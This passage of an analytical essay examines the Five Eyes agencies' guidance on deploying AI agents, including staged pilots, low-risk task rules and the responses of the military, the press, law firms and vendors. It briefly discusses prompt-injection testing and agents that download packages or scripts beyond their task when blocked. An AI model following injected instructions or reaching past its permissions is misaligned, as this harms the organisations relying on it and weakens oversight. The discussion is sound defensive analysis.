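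A task has to be both low-risk and non-sensitive. An agent that summarises employees' medical notes handles sensitive data even if it can't change anything. An agent that controls a lift may handle no sensitive data, but its mistakes could injure someone. An agent that labels photographs for a company's public catalogue would probably meet both conditions. The agencies define neither term, but they advise classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which gives an organisation a way to judge risk.

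### Whether the task needs an agent

The agencies advise organisations to consider "a full spectrum of solutions" where possible before using an agent for a repetitive task. These solutions include reducing or dropping work that has little value. In its May blog post, as reposted by New Business, NCSC-UK similarly asks organisations to consider whether they really need AI.

Suppose an employee copies 40 orders a day from a web form into an accounts system. A short script could do this, and it would never follow an instruction that someone typed into the comments box. If the accounts system can import orders directly, nobody needs to copy them. An agent is worth considering when orders arrive as emails and scanned letters in too many formats for fixed rules to handle.

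The agencies distinguish agents from earlier systems by their ability to pursue underspecified objectives, but they recommend agents for "repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks", which ordinary software often does best. An organisation that follows this advice may find few tasks for which an agent is both acceptable and clearly better than a script.

### Staged deployment

For the tasks that remain, the agencies recommend starting with little access and autonomy and increasing both in stages. Organisations should evaluate agents continuously to decide when to expand an agent's scope and when to reduce it after failures. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes the British agency's advice to start with "tightly bounded pilots using clearly defined tasks". Neither text gives a threshold for moving to the next stage, so each organisation has to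 set its own.

Suppose a company wants an agent to book its meeting rooms and receives about 30 requests a day. The agent can see each room's size and when it is free, but not meeting titles, which might reveal planned redundancies. At every stage, the booking system blocks the agent from cancelling or moving another person's booking. The same limit would have protected the stranger who lost a place in the Australian gym class.

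| Stage | What the agent may do | What the company needs to see before the next stage | What should reduce the agent's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting | Propose a room, which an employee then books | 300 correct suggestions in a row, and no success for testers who plant instructions in requests | Repeated errors, which end the pilot |
| Booking with checks | Book free rooms, while an employee checks every booking the same day | 300 correct bookings in a row, and a successful rehearsal of switching the agent off | Any attempt to change another person's booking, which returns the agent to suggesting |
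| Booking alone | Book free rooms and move its own bookings, while an employee checks 20 a week | A new risk assessment before the agent takes on any other work | A serious error, or a new model or tool, which brings back daily checks |

The figure is 300 because an agent that made mistakes in 1 per cent of cases would have only about a 5 per cent chance of getting 300 right in a row (0.99^300). At 30 requests a day, the company would need ten working days to test this. To rule out an error rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence, it would need about 3,000 correct bookings, which would take 100 working days.

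A pilot can reveal common mistakes fairly quickly, but little about rare disasters. The company has to prevent those by limiting the agent's access, however well the pilot goes. Weekly checks are also slow to detect a decline. If the agent's error rate rose to 5 per cent, a random sample of 20 bookings would still have about a 36 per cent chance of containing no mistakes.

The agencies recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. They also want designers to ensure that agents approved for low-risk work can't move into higher-risk work on their own. Software can therefore reduce an agent's autonomy immediately, but a person should decide whether to increase it. If the company later wants the agent to book and pay for outside venues, 600 correct room bookings would be weak evidence of how the agent would handle money.

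### Low-risk tasks and high-stakes actions

The agencies open the guidance by describing agents that already "support mission-critical capabilities" in critical infrastructure and defence, but on the same page they limit agents to low-risk tasks. Later they require approval from several agents and a person for "high stakes actions", and they recommend keeping "high-risk agents" in separate domains. An organisation that strictly followed the low-risk rule would have no high-risk agents to separate.

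The opening may describe what organisations do, while the rule states what they should do. The controls for high-stakes actions would then help organisations that have already gone further than the agencies advise. This makes sense for a document aimed partly at critical infrastructure operators, some of whom won't switch off a working agent on voluntary advice alone. But the agencies don't explain this or say whether such operators should withdraw their agents.

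A low-risk task can also lead to a high-stakes action. An agent tidying a folder of old newsletters might find the only copy of a signed contract, and deleting it would do serious harm. The approval rules would catch that deletion, provided the system could recognise it as high-stakes.

The rule in the introduction includes the word "only" and has no end date, so it appears to apply even after an agent has proved itself. In its announcement of 1 May, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also advised organisations both to deploy agents incrementally and to limit them to low-risk tasks. An agent can gain autonomy within low-risk work, as the booking agent does, without breaking the rule. Some readers may still treat the rule as temporary, and the agencies' conclusion gives this reading some support because it advises organisations to begin with low-risk tasks.

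The agencies may instead mean the risk that remains after an organisation has added controls. Paying suppliers might then count as low-risk if the agent could pay only known suppliers, and no more than £100 a day. That seems reasonable when software enforces a small limit. But an organisation that trusts its filters too much could use the same argument to approve almost anything.

The text best supports reading the rule as a limit on the whole task. On that reading, the high-stakes controls are a precaution against unplanned actions and are also meant for organisations that have already exceeded the limit. The agencies could have prevented the confusion with one paragraph. On the Privacy Guides forum, one user found the rule hard to reconcile with the many organisations that have put Microsoft's Copilot on employees' laptops. Another thought the agencies were mainly concerned with AI that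 runs without human approval. The agencies do worry most about such systems, but the rule contains no exception for supervised agents.

### What the governments were doing

The NSA, which helped write the guidance, is part of the US Defense Department, where the use of agents grew quickly. In December 2025, the department launched GenAI.mil, which gives its personnel access to commercial AI models. By September 2026, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used it, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*. Earlier that year, an official said personnel had created 100,000 agents. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, puts the number at more than half a million. Google supplies the tool for building these agents, so it has a commercial interest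 in a large number.

The totals don't show how many agents do risky work. The platform helps with office tasks, and many of the agents may do little more than draft or summarise text. But the number of agents alone makes careful adoption difficult. Checking the permissions of 500,000 agents at ten minutes each would take more than 83,000 hours, or about 46 years for one full-time employee.

Harper also reports that the department plans to put advanced models on its secret and top-secret networks. Any agents personnel build there would probably handle sensitive data, which the rule forbids.

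The US Army's Task Force Lexington is a clearer comparison. According to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), Army Cyber Command set it up in April. The task force began with a few roles, such as data engineer, and has since planned an entire cyber protection team of agents. It trains the agents and runs them in a sandbox. People then check their work, retrain them and gradually let them operate on the Army's part of the Defense Department's network.

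This is a good example of staged deployment, but the task is not low-risk, because an agent that wrongly blocks traffic on a military network could cut off people who depend on it. The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said the guardrails draw on lessons from operating, defending and "attacking a network", and that the Army reduces them over time. The agencies also recommend expanding autonomy, but with continued human oversight, and they don't suggest removing hard limits along the way. Eubank said none of the agents had "strayed to this point". He is responsible for the programme, and DefenseScoop doesn't report an independent check.

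Another American project, a tool meant to give military commanders new target options, is much further from low-risk work. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reports that concerns persist about the power and governance of such agents. Even if a commander makes the final choice, a bad option could contribute to someone's death.

The military argument for moving faster is that waiting is also dangerous. Army officials told DefenseScoop that adversaries already use AI against the United States and that the technology is too powerful to leave aside. The Pentagon's top AI officer, who was not commenting on the guidance, made a broader version of the argument when he rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

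The agencies wrote the guidance partly for defence and included no exception for urgent military needs, although an armed force may reasonably accept risks that a retailer shouldn't. Britain's planned Cyber Shield would also exceed the low-risk limit. The American projects don't show how the Australian, Canadian or New Zealand forces use agents.

### The press and the law firms

Most reporters presented the guidance as a call to slow down. Cybersecurity Dive quoted the low-risk rule near the top of its article and contrasted it with businesses racing to adopt agents. The Register called agentic AI "too wonky for rapid rollout" in its headline, as listed by the news aggregator PulseAugur.

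ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* gave the most restrictive reading of the advice, summarising it as using agents "only where strictly necessary". The agencies ask organisations to consider alternatives, but they don't require proof that an agent is necessary. CyberScoop took the central message to be that agents don't need an entirely new security discipline.

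Seven weeks later, the alliance's June statement on cyber threats from advanced AI led to almost the opposite headline in The American Conservative, *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI* (Berger, 2026). Someone who read only headlines could have concluded that the agencies had changed their minds.

Law firms paid more attention to how the voluntary advice might become binding. Crowell & Moring pointed to the US Defense Department's plans to set mandatory cybersecurity requirements for the AI it buys. Congress told the department to base these on existing reference documents to the "maximum extent feasible". The guidance is one of the few official documents on agent security, so parts of it could end up in contracts. The department might then require its suppliers to follow advice that its own units don't fully follow.

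Mayer Brown thinks the guidance could influence regulators and industry standards for responsible use. Such standards can matter in a negligence case, where a court asks whether a company took reasonable care. If an agent with access to every customer's file leaked them, the customers' lawyers could point out that six government agencies had warned against such access, and the company would have to explain why it allowed it. The court could still decide that the company had acted reasonably, since the guidance isn't law.

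Mayer Brown also suggests weighing the recommendations against business priorities, the pace of innovation and the company's tolerance for risk. This is normal advice for a client, but it is softer than the agencies' instruction to put containment ahead of efficiency. Both firms sell advice on compliance and contracts, so they benefit when companies take new guidance seriously. Their predictions are plausible, but neither firm identifies a court or regulator that has relied on the document.

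### Analysts, vendors and security practitioners

Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* welcomed the caution and contrasted it with Silicon Valley's culture. Forrester, which sells research and advice, expects public and private organisations to adopt the guidance. It argues that the guidance matches its own AEGIS framework "almost point for point" and that the framework's 39 controls show how to apply the advice.

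One important difference is that Forrester considers existing security frameworks insufficient for agents, while the agencies want organisations to manage agents within them. The agencies admit that the frameworks have gaps, so the two positions are closer than they sound. Still, a company doesn't need to buy a new framework to follow the guidance.

Xage, a security company, similarly presented its product as a way to turn the guidance into zero trust for agents. A product may help with some recommendations, such as checking each request, but a company still has to decide for itself whether a task is low-risk and whether to drop it. Vendors have little reason to emphasise the advice to consider not using an agent.

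Information Security Buzz quotes Rajeev Raghunarayan, who leads sales and marketing strategy at the security company Averlon. He agreed with the guidance's focus on permissions but thought network access deserved equal attention, because an agent that can't complete a task may download packages or scripts to help. The incidents in the summer supported his view, and NCSC-UK put much more emphasis on network restrictions in August.

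Steven Swift, managing director of the security firm Suzu Labs, criticised NCSC-UK's May blog post for listing "a bunch of legacy security best practices" instead of measures specific to agents. He wants software to treat a model's output as untrusted input, check it between steps and stop the process if a check fails. If it doesn't stop, a system may detect an injected instruction and carry on anyway. His firm could profit from demand for specialist advice, but the technical argument is sound.

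Swift's criticism fits the blog post better than it fits the joint guidance, in which the agencies recommend several measures specific to agents, such as checking for goal drift and limiting delegation. They also recommend monitoring that can trigger pauses, though they say less clearly than Swift that a failed check should stop the work.

Swift also doubts that naming an accountable person achieves much, because that person can blame the AI and point to guardrails that only look responsible. The best reply is to give the risk owner duties that others can verify. If the owner has to approve the agent's permissions, rehearse a shutdown and record both, an investigator can check whether they did. Swift still thinks a named person is useful when failures become frequent enough to create pressure for improvement.

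### Is the advice too cautious or too weak?

The strongest objection to the low-risk rule is that following it may mean giving up large benefits to avoid unlikely losses. Suppose an agent would save a company £600 a month, but a serious mistake would cost £100,000. If the chance of such a mistake is 1 per cent a month, the expected monthly loss is £1,000 and the agent isn't worth using. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is £100 and the agent is worth using.

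The company would need to know which figure is more accurate, but the agencies consider current evaluations too unreliable to show this. If the worst mistake would cost only £1,000, the expected loss is £10 or £1, and the agent is worthwhile either way. The low-risk rule therefore makes sense while failure rates are uncertain. The case for it should weaken as evaluations improve, but the agencies don't say what evidence would persuade them to relax it.

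International competition adds to the pressure. China's policy on agents supports a national plan for 90 per cent AI integration in key industries by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring. A company that limits its agents may fall behind one that doesn't. But careful companies can still learn from low-risk pilots and build the permissions and logs they would need for more ambitious work.

The long, unranked list of recommendations is a more practical problem, since a team with one security specialist can't implement them all at once. But the adoption rule gives that team a sensible place to start. The team can first choose a harmless task and remove any access the task doesn't need, which makes many of the remaining controls less urgent.

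The agencies also can't make organisations comply. Binding rules would have more force, but they usually take longer to write and change, and agents were developing quickly. NCSC-UK issued stricter interim advice within four months. But the organisations most willing to take risks are also the most likely to ignore voluntary advice.

The joint guidance offers little help tailored to small firms, although the PocketOS case shows that one mistaken action can badly harm them. NCSC-UK partly addressed this with further advice in August. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reports that this advice is meant for small and medium organisations as well as large ones. A small firm that lacks the staff to build a sandbox can still refuse to connect an agent to its live database or its bank account.

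### Evidence of changed practice

There is little public evidence that the guidance has changed what organisations do. Several official measures followed it, but their timing or stated purpose suggests other causes. GSA had drafted its contract clause and NIST had begun work on standards for agents before the guidance came out. Infosecurity Magazine links NCSC-UK's August advice to incidents involving AI models. The Army set up its task force in April, and Eubank attributed its guardrails to experience with human operators.

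There is equally little evidence from insurers. Libatique writes in *Five Eyes warning*, an article in an insurance trade publication, that the governance of agents will increasingly affect whom insurers cover and on what terms. The article doesn't name an insurer that has changed its prices, questions or exclusions. A change would be easy to recognise, such as a new question on an application form about whether agents can delete backups or make payments without approval.

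Meanwhile, companies were planning to use many more agents. Crowell & Moring cites a prediction by the research firm Gartner that the average Fortune 500 company will run 150,000 agents within two years. Only 13 per cent of organisations believe they have adequate governance for them. Gartner sells advice on technology and may be wrong, but its forecast suggests that large companies plan to go beyond a few careful pilots.

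The guidance may still have had effects that outsiders cannot see. A company that decides not to give an agent access to its payroll rarely announces it, and a security team may have used the document to win an internal argument. Cyber insurance policies commonly run for a year, so an insurer that changed its terms in May might not have applied the new terms to all its customers by December.
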